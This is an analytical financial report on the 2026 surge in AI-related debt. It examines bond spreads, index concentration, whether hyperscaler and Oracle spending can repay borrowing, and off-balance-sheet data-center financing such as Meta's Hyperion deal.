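The rush made borrowing more expensive. Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, calculated that new AI-related bonds had an average concession of about 18 basis points in the first days of November, compared with about 8 since the start of 2025. Other borrowers paid less than 7. The November average is based on only a few sales, but these were very large.

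An 18-basis-point concession costs the borrower $45 million a year on a $25 billion sale. Owners of older bonds could lose far more. FTSE Russell's investment-grade indexes include about $500 billion of the five companies' debt, with an average duration of 8.4 years, according to Hedgeweek. If the spread on all of it rose by 18 basis points, its market value would fall by about $7.6 billion. The actual loss was probably smaller because a concession on one company's new bond need not raise the spread on every other bond by the same amount.

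John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubts that another half or full percentage point of interest would discourage companies from borrowing if they expect AI to return 30% or more. In that case, spreads will have to widen until enough investors want the bonds.

### Shares and bonds after the November warnings

Technology shares had their worst day of the month on November 5, before most of the warnings. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Investors feared that Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would restrict data-center construction. Reuters reported on nervous lenders four days later, and Fitch's outlook and JPMorgan's forecast came more than two weeks after the fall. Lynam had warned about debt supply on November 3, but the election is a much more obvious explanation.

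Corporate bonds were already weakening before that day. By Lynam's measure, the average investment-grade spread was 89 basis points on November 4, only 4 below the year's high, set in March. The high-yield spread was 324 basis points, 11 below its March high. Lynam thought both would probably rise slightly above those highs by early December.

Brill wrote on November 30 that investment-grade spreads "remain in the high-70-basis-point range". If that figure was current, the market had calmed, even though companies had sold about $80 billion of AI-related debt in November. But Brill's issuance figures stop before the rush of October 29, and the spread figure might be just as old. Different indexes can also give slightly different averages. S&P still considered spreads unusually narrow on December 4, so a large and lasting rise in November is unlikely. It is less certain whether spreads briefly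 passed the March high.

There is no sign that the warnings from Fitch or JPMorgan moved prices. Both described problems that bond investors had been discussing since at least September. Goldman Sachs expects only slightly wider spreads in 2027, according to 观点网's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). The bank also expects AI-related debt to keep diverging from the rest of the market, and it recommends holding less debt from technology companies and more from banks, health care companies and energy companies.

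### What a steady average reveals

The case for absorption depends heavily on the narrow average spread in Bloomberg's index of US corporate bonds, but the five hyperscalers make up 4.85% of that index. If their spread doubled from 115 to 230 basis points and nothing else changed, the average would rise by only about 6 basis points. Investors in hyperscaler bonds could lose heavily while the average, which financial news reports usually quote, barely moved.

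The average is much better evidence about other borrowers. If AI companies were using up the money available to everyone, banks, insurers and drug makers would also have to offer wider spreads. But those other borrowers were attracting large order books in September. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said investors still had cash but increasingly preferred to spend it elsewhere. 정 quotes AllianceBernstein's head of investment-grade credit, who sees no sign that higher borrowing costs are limiting fundraising.

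In roughly the first ten months of 2026, US investment-grade bonds returned only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries. At a spread of about 80 basis points, they should have returned an extra 0.67 points. The 0.57-point shortfall is consistent with spreads widening by about 9 basis points, given the index's duration of 6.4. The market as a whole therefore weakened somewhat as it absorbed record supply, and investors lost most of a year's extra yield for lending to companies rather than the government.

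The evidence so far suggests that the market can absorb the supply in the sense that highly rated companies can sell the bonds they want to sell. None of the hyperscalers appears to have canceled a sale for lack of buyers, and Microsoft could probably have sold more. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that they can do so without affecting prices. AI borrowers' concessions more than doubled in November, and their spreads are well above those of similarly rated companies. Strain is clearest among the companies that borrow most often, as one would expect if supply were the cause. But this pattern also fits Slok's explanation, because the same companies are taking on the most debt.

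### How much new money 2027 would need

Goldman Sachs predicts record US investment-grade issuance of $2.4 trillion in 2027, but net issuance of only $1.15 trillion. Net issuance excludes bonds that replace maturing ones. When a company repays a $10 billion bond and sells a new one for the same amount, investors can buy the new bond with the money they were repaid. They need to put additional money into corporate bonds only to cover net issuance.

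AI companies account for a larger share of net issuance than of gross issuance because they have few old bonds to replace. Microsoft, for example, has $4 billion of notes from 2017 due in February, less than a sixth of its October sale. JPMorgan expects $450 billion of high-grade AI bonds in 2027. If about 70% of this is in dollars, as in Brill's figures for 2026, and almost none of it replaces older debt, AI would account for about 27% of net US issuance and 13% of gross.

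The five hyperscalers' $500 billion of bonds would make up about 5% of a $10 trillion market, a very rough estimate of the market's size. Net issuance of $1.15 trillion would expand such a market by more than 11% in a year, compared with the 4% to 5% that JPMorgan's strategists consider usual. Existing bonds might pay $400 billion to $500 billion of interest, much of which investors reinvest in the market. The remaining $650 billion or more would have to come from savings, insurance premiums, foreign buyers and investors who sell other assets.

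This sum is large, but investors may be able to absorb it. Foreigners alone bought $304 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, and yields of 5% to 6% attract pension funds and insurers. Private investment funds also have $4.6 trillion in client commitments that they have not yet invested, according to Goldman Sachs. Most of this money is for other purposes, such as buying companies, and the funds that make loans have just had a record year for defaults. Private funds could finance some data-center projects that would otherwise rely on the bond market, but they are unlikely to replace it.

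JPMorgan estimates that investors have room for another $1.7 trillion of hyperscaler bonds, enough to cover 2027 borrowing several times over. But that is the total they could eventually hold, and they could still struggle to absorb $67 billion in about a week.

### Index funds buy more from whoever borrows more

Some buyers take new hyperscaler bonds almost automatically, because index funds have to follow each borrower's growing weight in the index.

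If one company's bonds make up $30 billion of a $1 trillion index, or 3%, a $10 billion fund that tracks the index owns $300 million of them. If the company then sells another $20 billion of bonds, it accounts for $50 billion out of $1.02 trillion, or 4.9%, and the fund needs to own $490 million. If its clients have not added any money, the fund has to sell $190 million of other companies' bonds to buy the new ones.

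These funds give AI borrowers dependable buyers. They also raise borrowing costs slightly for other borrowers, because they sell other bonds to buy the new ones. The five hyperscalers' weight in the Bloomberg index rose from 2.67% at the end of 2024 to 4.85%, according to figures from the consultancy bfinance in Hedgeweek. Their bonds have longer maturities than average, so they account for 6.3% of the index's sensitivity to interest rates.

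The concentration is much greater among AA bonds. AI-linked companies, including Nvidia, make up 34.6% of Bloomberg's AA corporate index, up from 0.6% in 2020, according to MetLife Investment Management. This matters even to some pension funds that own none of the bonds, because pension accounts commonly use AA yields to calculate what future pensions are worth today. A lower yield increases the reported debt for the same future payments.

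Downgrades could therefore hurt a pension fund by raising the value of the payments it has promised. If the AI companies pay 0.4 percentage points more than the rest of the AA index and all of them lost their AA ratings, the index's average yield would fall by about 0.14 points. For a fund with $1 billion of promised payments and a duration of 12, the value of those payments would rise by about $17 million. The fund would also lose money on any downgraded bonds it owned. A simultaneous downgrade of every AI company is an extreme case, but one large company leaving the index would have a similar, smaller effect.

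Funds that automatically buy bonds in an index may also have to sell them when they leave it. About $94 billion of Oracle's bonds would leave the investment-grade indexes if further downgrades made the company ineligible. That equals a quarter of all the high-yield bonds Goldman Sachs expects US companies to sell in 2027. Bloomberg's indexes use the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a cut by S&P alone would not necessarily remove Oracle's bonds.

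Most corporate bonds belong to investors who choose what to buy, and many of them limit how much they hold from any one company. Moran said in September that some institutions were close to those limits once they counted debt from related structures, such as data-center vehicles backed by a technology company. For example, an insurer that limits its Meta holdings to $500 million might own $350 million of Meta's ordinary bonds and $120 million of debt from a data center that relies on Meta's rent and guarantee. It could then buy only $30 million more, although it would have room for $150 million if it counted only the ordinary bonds.

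Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities expects this problem to grow because neoclouds and developers will increasingly depend on the same few technology companies for guarantees and long contracts, and all of that debt can count toward the same limits.

A limit on holdings in any one company constrains a specialized investor much sooner than a broad one. The average hyperscaler is about 1% of the whole corporate index, well below a typical limit of a few percent. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together make up about a third of the AA index, or around 11% each on average. A fund that buys only AA bonds and has a 5% limit per company would have to hold less than half the index's weight in an average one of the three. As their weight grows, more of each new sale has to go to investors who usually buy lower-rated bonds and expect the wider spreads those bonds pay. This may be one reason AA companies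 are paying spreads closer to those on BBB bonds.

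## Will the spending earn enough to repay the debt?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could probably repay what they owe now even if AI earned them very little. In mid-2026 each owed less than one year's EBITDA, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. Much of that EBITDA comes from businesses that predate the AI boom, such as advertising and online retail. The return on AI matters more for the debt these companies have yet to take on. It also matters a great deal for Oracle, which owed more than four years' EBITDA and depends on OpenAI for about half of its contracted future revenue.

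### The case that it will

Brill calculates that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion, or $1.13 of extra debt for each extra dollar of EBITDA. Lenders usually see a debt-to-EBITDA ratio above 4 as a sign of strain. At an interest rate of 5.5%, the extra debt costs about $20 billion a year, or 6% of the extra EBITDA.

Brill also cites a forecast that the companies' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 through 2029. Three years of such growth would multiply EBITDA by 2.2, so the companies could double their debt and still owe slightly less relative to their earnings. Brill expects this growth, together with slower growth in capex, to raise free cash flow from about minus $200 billion in 2027 to above zero by 2029.

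Comparisons with earlier booms give some support to this view. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that companies are investing more intensely than in the dotcom years, but that their financing has so far been less fragile. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their annual capex, three times the ratio at the dotcom peak. They have since used up part of that cushion. The main risk, according to S&P Global, is that companies switch from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending.

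A ratio of 1.13 makes the forecasts look safer than they are. JPMorgan estimates that the four richest companies will have roughly $725 billion in operating cash flow in 2026. If EBITDA started from that figure and grew by 20% a year instead of 30%, it would be $340 billion lower in 2029. That is more than the shortfall Brill expects in 2027, so the companies would have to cut their spending or keep borrowing.

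The recovery also requires revenue to keep rising while capex growth slows. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes both will happen around 2028. But if AI proves very profitable, the companies will have good reason to build even more, which could keep free cash flow negative.

Forecasters have already pushed back the date when they expect cash flow to recover. In a report published before Oracle's July downgrade, S&P expected cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028 and capex to reach $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK. By August, it expected the recovery in 2029 and capex of more than $1.3 trillion as early as 2027, though for six companies instead of five. In July, FactSet (2026) still expected Alphabet and Microsoft to avoid negative or near-zero free cash flow in their 2026 financial years. A month later, S&P forecast negative free cash flow for both.

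### Why EBITDA flatters a company that buys chips

EBITDA excludes the cost of replacing equipment. This makes it a poor guide to how much debt a company that rents out AI chips can repay, though it is a reasonable guide for companies that need little new equipment.

Suppose a software company and a chip-rental company each have EBITDA of $30 billion and debt of $60 billion, so both have a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 2. The chip-rental company's chips cost $100 billion. The table ignores interest and tax.

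| | Software company | Chip company, if chips last five years | Chip company, if chips last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly cost of replacing chips | – | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| Left to repay debt | $30 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Years needed to repay $60 billion | 2 | 6 | 12 |

If a chip's useful life is one year shorter, the chip company needs twice as long to repay its debt, but its EBITDA and debt ratio stay the same. The hyperscalers are between these two companies, and their spending is making them more like the chip company. In one recent quarter, Microsoft put roughly two-thirds of its capital spending into short-lived processors, according to PPC Land (2026).

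Depreciation also reaches the accounts late, because a company spreads an asset's price over the years it expects to use it. The five hyperscalers spent $1.1 trillion on capex over the past five years, or about $220 billion a year, and analysts expect them to spend $5.3 trillion more by 2030, according to S&P Global. That is about $1.1 trillion a year. If spending stays at the higher rate, annual depreciation will eventually approach that amount, over $800 billion more than the old rate of spending would produce.

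If EBITDA grew 30% a year from $725 billion, it would be about $870 billion higher by 2029. The forecast Brill cites could therefore come true and still leave the companies with little extra profit once depreciation catches up. They could pay their interest, but the new data centers would have added little to the money available to repay principal.

### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

In the best-known skeptical estimate, from October, Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on investment. It expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. In *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, Cooter (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain had recently found a similar mismatch.

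Gartner's method depends on how much of the money that customers spend on AI reaches the companies that own the chips. A company that sells an AI program may own no data centers, so it keeps part of the price for staff and profit and pays a cloud company for computing. Gartner attributes no more than 30% of AI revenue to the underlying infrastructure, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026).

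If $3.6 trillion is 30% of the total, customers would spend about $12 trillion on AI through 2030. Hong's total of $4.4 trillion "by 2030" is presumably revenue for that year alone, since 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion. If half of the $12 trillion reached the owners instead of 30%, the gap would shrink to $2.5 trillion, and at 71% it would disappear. Several hyperscalers also sell their own AI products and keep the customer's whole payment on those sales.

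Gartner's cutoff date makes the gap look larger, because some of the missing $4.9 trillion may arrive after it. Gartner expects annual AI capital spending to approach $2 trillion in 2030, and chips bought that year could earn money until about 2035. If companies keep spending at the current pace, Gartner thinks the earliest they could earn a 12% return is the end of 2032.

Other parts of the calculation may make the gap look too small. Gartner does not list electricity or staff among the costs. The $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than the $7.5 trillion of AI capex that Gartner forecasts for 2025 through 2030, and $1 trillion seems too little to cover six years of interest and 12% returns. Gartner may be counting only the value that the assets will lose by 2030.

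Lenders can be repaid even if shareholders earn much less than 12%. JPMorgan's forecast implies $4.1 trillion of AI debt from 2027 through 2031. At 6%, interest on all of it would be about $250 billion a year. Data-center owners could pay that interest five times over from the $1.3 trillion that Gartner's figures imply for 2030.

But the owners would also have to replace their equipment. If $7.5 trillion of chips and buildings lasted eight years on average, replacement would cost about $940 billion a year. That would leave less than $150 billion to pay for electricity and staff and to repay principal. On Gartner's figures, AI revenue could cover the interest, but repaying the principal would require money from the hyperscalers' other businesses or new loans.

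Gartner also warns that more than $3.5 trillion of AI spending could face impairment by the end of 2030. When a company no longer expects to earn back what an asset cost, it records an impairment by lowering the asset's value in its accounts. This requires no cash payment, but for lenders with chips as collateral, it would be a sign that the chips had lost much of their value.

Gartner is most pessimistic about neoclouds. It expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). If growth is steady, spending would total about $460 billion over the four years, too little for most providers to recover their costs before the current chips need replacing.

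Gartner's forecast is hard to reconcile with contracts customers have already signed. In mid-2026, Oracle and CoreWeave together had about $742 billion of contracted future revenue. Some of it will arrive after 2030, and some of Oracle's is unrelated to AI. Gartner may also define the market more narrowly. If these differences don't explain the gap, either the forecast is too low or customers will not pay everything they have promised.

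### What AI brings in so far

Hyperscalers do not publish their return on AI investment, Nangle reported, so outsiders rely on partial figures. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft's AI business was earning revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, according to PPC Land. Microsoft had added $80.1 billion of property and equipment in nine months, an annual rate of about $107 billion, so its AI revenue was about a third of this spending. The equipment will earn money for several years and some of it serves other customers, so this ratio is not necessarily bad, but revenue would have to grow a lot to cover the cost.

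Much of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also depend on investors. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would need almost ten years to spend the more than $175 billion it has committed to cloud computing. Anthropic and the companies building data centers for it must therefore expect Anthropic to grow very quickly.

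BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* cites reports in December that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, which gave lenders a reason to doubt such plans. The quarter still had almost four weeks left, so OpenAI was presumably on course to miss the goal. Its revenue may still be growing fast, but suppliers have borrowed based on its plans, and a revenue shortfall would leave OpenAI more dependent on new investors to pay them.

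S&P says this demand is strong now but could weaken. The leading AI developers might fail to raise more money, or they might stop selling their services below cost, and customers would then buy less. Businesses could also cut their AI spending if they gained too little from it. S&P does not think these risks affect the industry's finances yet, but it expects them to matter when cloud contracts come up for renewal.

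Delays can reduce the return even when demand is strong. S&P Global (2026) lists limited power supply among the factors that affect where companies can build data centers, what the centers cost to run and whether they remain viable. If chips with a five-year useful life wait a year for a grid connection, they will earn money for only four years before newer models overtake them. Local opposition can also cause delays, and people across the United States protested against data-center expansion in July 2026.

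### How agencies turn doubts into limits

A company can exceed a rating agency's limit on debt to EBITDA without borrowing more if its EBITDA falls. If the limit is 4.5, a company with EBITDA of $30 billion can owe up to $135 billion. If its EBITDA falls to $27 billion, it can owe only $121.5 billion. The agencies also adjust the published figures; S&P, for example, counts some leases and guarantees as debt.

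Stronger companies have to meet stricter standards to keep their ratings. For example, S&P has a negative outlook on Meta's AA- rating. It expects Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, and Meta's debt ratio to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to above 1 in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

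A ratio of 1 is still very low, and Meta could easily pay its lenders. S&P is more concerned that debt is rising quickly while nobody knows when the spending will pay off. Meta's free cash flow was already minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). S&P also said Meta's ability to make money from AI was "more limited than that of its peers". Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can rent new data centers to cloud customers, while Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising on its own apps.

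Meta disagreed, saying it saw major opportunities for new products. Its executives have described plans for subscriptions, transaction fees and possibly advertising in AI services, according to 凤凰网's *标普下调Meta AA-评级展望至负面* (2026). Meta is also planning a cloud business that would sell access to AI models or raw computing capacity. S&P could compare revenue from that business directly with the cost of the data centers. Advertising is harder to judge, because better AI may increase sales on Instagram by an amount no one knows.

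S&P could lower Meta's rating within two years. One cut would leave Meta far above junk, but it would move the company's bonds out of Bloomberg's AA index, in which AI companies have a large weight. Bloomberg's indexes use the lower rating when a company has only two. Moody's rates Meta Aa3 and Fitch does not rate it, according to a July table in GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*.

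### Oracle has the least room for error

Oracle reported $129.5 billion of debt for May 2026, about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. S&P's adjusted ratio for the same month was 3.6. The agencies calculate the ratio differently and have set different limits, as Ranganathan reported in August.

| Agency | Rating and outlook | Limit on debt to EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, stable | 4.5, if Oracle stays above it |
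| Fitch | BBB | 3.5, or 4 with rents included |
| Moody's | Baa2, negative | – |

S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, on July 9. Oracle had said it would put $90 billion to $95 billion into capital spending in the financial year ending in May 2027, while S&P had expected $60 billion. S&P now forecasts a free cash flow deficit of almost $42 billion for the year, up from its earlier forecast of $24 billion. It admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest.

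S&P expects Oracle's ratio to peak at 4.4. If debt matches S&P's forecast but EBITDA falls 2% short, the ratio would reach 4.5. S&P would tolerate a short breach, though, and it believes Oracle is determined to keep its investment-grade rating. Oracle raised $5 billion in February from preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares, and planned to sell another $20 billion of equity during 2026.

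Oracle's shares had lost 47% in 2026 by December 1, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). At that price, the company would have to sell almost twice as many shares to raise $20 billion as it would have at the start of the year.

OpenAI is the biggest risk. It accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue in May. By November the total had grown to $664 billion and OpenAI's share had fallen to about 45%, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). That is still about $300 billion. If the contracts last five years, OpenAI will have to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year while also paying its other suppliers.

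Oracle leases data centers for 15 to 19 years, but its customers sign contracts for up to five. By the latest count, Oracle has committed to $288 billion of leases that have not yet started. Spread evenly over 17 years, they would cost about $17 billion a year, more than half of Oracle's current EBITDA. About 70% of the payments would fall due after a five-year customer contract had ended.

If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find new tenants, possibly at lower rents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, but Oracle relies much more on outside customers. It also faces new competition from SpaceX, which has begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta may do something similar. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic was a 180-day lease that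 either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and a lease that short gives very little security to anyone lending against a 15-year building.

Oracle has improved its finances by asking customers to pay in advance. In the first quarter of its current financial year, it spent $28.5 billion on capex, yet its free cash flow was only minus $5.4 billion. This implies that its operations generated about $23 billion in three months, three times what its EBITDA would suggest. Prepayments probably explain much of the difference. They reduce the amount Oracle has to borrow and shift more of the risk to customers, but Oracle cannot collect that money again when it provides the service. One good quarter of operating cash flow is therefore weak evidence that the business can fund itself.

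Oracle's management expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year, which runs from December 2027 through May 2028. S&P expects this to happen by the 2029 financial year and would consider another downgrade if it no longer believed Oracle was on track.

Investors have become much more worried since the July downgrade. Five-year credit default swaps on Oracle rose from about 300 basis points in mid-November to 356 on November 25, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). They reached a record 384.87 on December 4. Assuming the usual 40% recovery, the December price implies a 27% chance of default within five years, though such figures tend to overstate the risk. The price rose after the OpenAI report, which suggests that investors see the two companies' finances as connected.

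Dubitsky is more pessimistic than the market, arguing that Oracle's debt is really 9.3 times its EBITDA and that its rating should be six notches lower. The ratio is presumably that high because it counts large commitments as debt before the data centers have started to earn anything. This is a fair estimate of what Oracle would owe if its customers disappeared, but too harsh a measure of its finances while they keep paying.

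Oracle would probably take some time to fall to junk. Under Bloomberg's rules, its bonds would leave the investment-grade index only after S&P cut its rating once more and either Moody's or Fitch cut it twice. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, called this a medium-term risk. But even a smaller downgrade could hurt, because Oracle's rating affects the interest on a $10 billion credit line and the funding of its Michigan data center. Higher interest would make it harder for Oracle to reach positive cash flow.

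Some large investors, such as Neuberger Berman, hold Oracle's bonds because they trust the company to protect its rating. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, is less comfortable. He noted that Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, has successfully risked the whole company several times, but said of bond investors, "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." The yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47% on December 4, which pays new buyers much more for taking that risk than the original lenders received.

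### Which results in 2027 would favor each side

The companies' 2027 results should show whether they are on the path that Brill and S&P expect. Many of the data centers will still be under construction, so the results cannot prove that AI will repay its full cost.

| Result | Would favor repayment | Would favor doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' combined free cash flow | About −$200 billion or better, and improving by the end of the year | Much worse, with no improvement by the end of the year |
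| EBITDA growth | Near 30%, with operating profit also rising strongly | Near 20%, or faster but with depreciation absorbing most of it |
| Meta | Substantial revenue from subscriptions or cloud services | A debt ratio well above 1 and little new revenue |
| Oracle, year to May 2027 | Free cash flow of −$42 billion or better, and an S&P ratio below 4.5 | A larger deficit, or a ratio that stays above 4.5 |
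| OpenAI | Payments to Oracle on schedule and revenue close to its goals | Requests to delay or reduce its commitments |
| Older AI chips | Renewed contracts at similar rents | Large write-downs or much lower rents |

Operating profit is a better test than EBITDA because it deducts depreciation, although a company can raise it by assuming that its chips will last longer. Renewal prices for older chips would help show whether that assumption is realistic.

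The implications of an early return to positive free cash flow would depend on its cause. If revenue had grown faster than expected, that would support the case for repayment and for AI investment in general. If the companies had canceled data centers for lack of customers, that might be good news for the hyperscalers' own bondholders, but not for lenders to Oracle, the neoclouds and the developers.

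## How much debt is out of sight, and how trouble could spread

Developers and neoclouds can often borrow only because a hyperscaler has promised to pay them rent or to guarantee their loans. The hyperscaler may not record that promise as debt until years later, if ever. Trouble at one large tenant could therefore hurt lenders who never bought its bonds.

### How Meta came to rent a data center it used to own

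The landmark deal of this kind is for Hyperion, Meta's two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a US research organization, uses it to explain how an off-balance-sheet vehicle works. Lecture slides from March, Van Nieuwerburgh's *Data Centers* (2026), add details of the construction and the bonds. The deal has these steps:

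1. Meta began building the campus in December 2024 as its only owner.
2. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital bought 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion. Meta kept 20%.
3. A new company, Beignet, borrowed $27.3 billion from bond investors to pay for the project. The bonds mature in 2049.
4. Meta manages the construction and pays for any delays and cost overruns.
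5. Meta will be the only tenant. It has signed five four-year leases in a row, running from 2029 to 2049, and its rent will repay the bondholders.
6. Meta can give up all or part of the campus when a lease comes up for renewal. The owners would then sell that part, and Meta would pay the difference if it sold for less than an agreed minimum.

The promise in the last step is a residual value guarantee. If the agreed minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. If it sold for $25 billion, Meta would owe nothing.

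At the price Blue Owl paid, the whole ownership stake was worth about $3.1 billion. Adding the debt values the project at $30.4 billion, of which lenders supplied 90%. Meta's own debt ratio at the end of 2025 was only 25%, or 4% with the company valued at its share price. Beignet's bondholders also have no general claim on Meta and can rely only on its promises in the leases and the guarantee.

S&P Global Ratings nevertheless rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Its webinar *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* explains the reasoning. The rating makes sense only because Meta is expected to pay one way or the other. Otherwise, a company funded 90% by debt, with a half-built data center, would be a very risky borrower.

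Beignet's bonds carry 6.58% interest, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is 1 to 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the difference comes to between $5 billion and $5.7 billion, which Meta pays through higher rent.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the cost mainly to protect its share price. Investors value Meta like a software company, and they might value it less generously if its accounts showed far more buildings and debt. Meta's shares were worth $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so preventing a fall of only about 0.35% would justify the $5.7 billion cost. Meta also gets flexibility, since a four-year lease roughly matches the life of a generation of chips.

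According to Van Nieuwerburgh, US rules require Meta to count a lease renewal only if it is at least 70% likely, and the guarantee only if a payment is probable. If there is a 60% chance that Meta renews and a 40% chance that it leaves, neither is likely enough to go on the balance sheet, even though one of them must happen. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". As of March, S&P left both obligations out of its adjusted measure of Meta's debt.

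### A cushion of 12 cents on the dollar

Lenders to a project usually look at its debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash available for debt payments ÷ debt payments due

Schmedders, citing Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper, puts the ratio for Hyperion at 1.12, or $1.12 of cash for every $1 due. Cash could therefore fall by about 11% (1 − 1/1.12) and still cover what is due. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许's account of a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, gives a ratio of about 1.15, which would allow a fall of about 13%.

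The cushion is small for a project of this size. If Beignet repays its debt in equal yearly installments from 2029 to 2049, it will owe bondholders about $2.5 billion a year. A ratio of 1.12 would give it about $2.8 billion to pay them with, leaving about $300 million to spare. If Meta gave up one-eighth of the campus and nobody else rented it, that would use up the cushion.

A thin cushion is less alarming when the income is a fixed rent than when it depends on sales. A hotel's income can fall by 11% in a bad year, but Hyperion's should hold steady as long as Meta keeps leasing the site and paying the rent. Other data-center deals have similar ratios. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, calculated an average ratio of 1.14 for $14 billion of notes that finance a Michigan campus. It rated them BBB, partly because the leases there last long enough to repay the notes without a renewal. Hyperion's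 leases don't, so its bondholders depend on the guarantee.

The next table estimates what the guarantee could cost Meta at each date when it may leave. It assumes equal yearly installments and an agreed minimum equal to the remaining debt. The actual minimum may differ, though Van Nieuwerburgh says it is high enough to pay off the bonds.

| Meta leaves in | Debt still owed | Meta pays if the campus sells for $10 billion |
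|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24 billion | $14 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| 2045 | $9 billion | Nothing |

Even the largest of these payments is only a tenth of what S&P expects Meta to spend on capex in 2026. Lenders are still at risk because Meta would be most likely to leave when AI computing was worth little. The campus would then sell for a low price, and Meta might face similar bills elsewhere.

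### What the estimates of hidden debt count

Hyperion is one of many such arrangements, and published estimates of the total range from under $1 trillion to more than $4 trillion. The estimates differ mostly because they count different commitments. Van Nieuwerburgh cites Moody's February figure, and Ma reports Moody's later figure and a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains the largest estimate.

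| Who counted | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | $970 billion, including $660 billion off the balance sheet | Hyperscalers' lease commitments |
| Moody's, mid-2026 | $1.2 trillion | Off-balance-sheet obligations similar to debt |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | $1.65 trillion | Off-balance-sheet leases and long-term purchases of chips and servers at five companies |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Just over $4 trillion | Debt already issued, plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

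More than $820 billion of the $1.2 trillion is for data centers still under construction. Much of this will move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets when the buildings open, so their reported debts could jump over the next few years even if they sign no new leases. Moody's considers the commitments equivalent to debt because the companies must pay the rent whether or not customers want the computing capacity.

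Nikkei found that hidden obligations had grown eightfold in four years, or by about 68% a year, and now exceed the $1.35 trillion that the same companies show on their books. The $1.35 trillion is much more than the companies' bonds and loans, so it presumably includes leases that have already started. "Hidden" is a slightly unfair word, because investors can find many of these obligations in the notes to quarterly accounts.

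The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It includes debt that everyone can see, so it is not an estimate of hidden debt. If about $1.35 trillion of it were visible debt, as in Nikkei's count, the other two-thirds would be promises of various kinds. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the figure is not a forecast of losses.

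Some of these promises are more burdensome than others. A company that has agreed to buy $10 billion of chips will receive the chips, and capex forecasts probably already include that $10 billion. A guarantee may never cost anything. Rent is closest to debt, but adding up future rent overstates how much a company effectively owes. A lease that costs $100 million a year for 15 years adds up to $1.5 billion, but at 6% interest it is equivalent to owing about $970 million today.

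It would also be a mistake to add these estimates to the totals for AI bonds and loans, because that would count some money twice. Meta's rent, for example, will repay Beignet's bonds.

On October 19, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing", but he had no estimate of the amount (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Hyperscalers do not have to report every arrangement, and S&P may not learn about a deal it has not rated.

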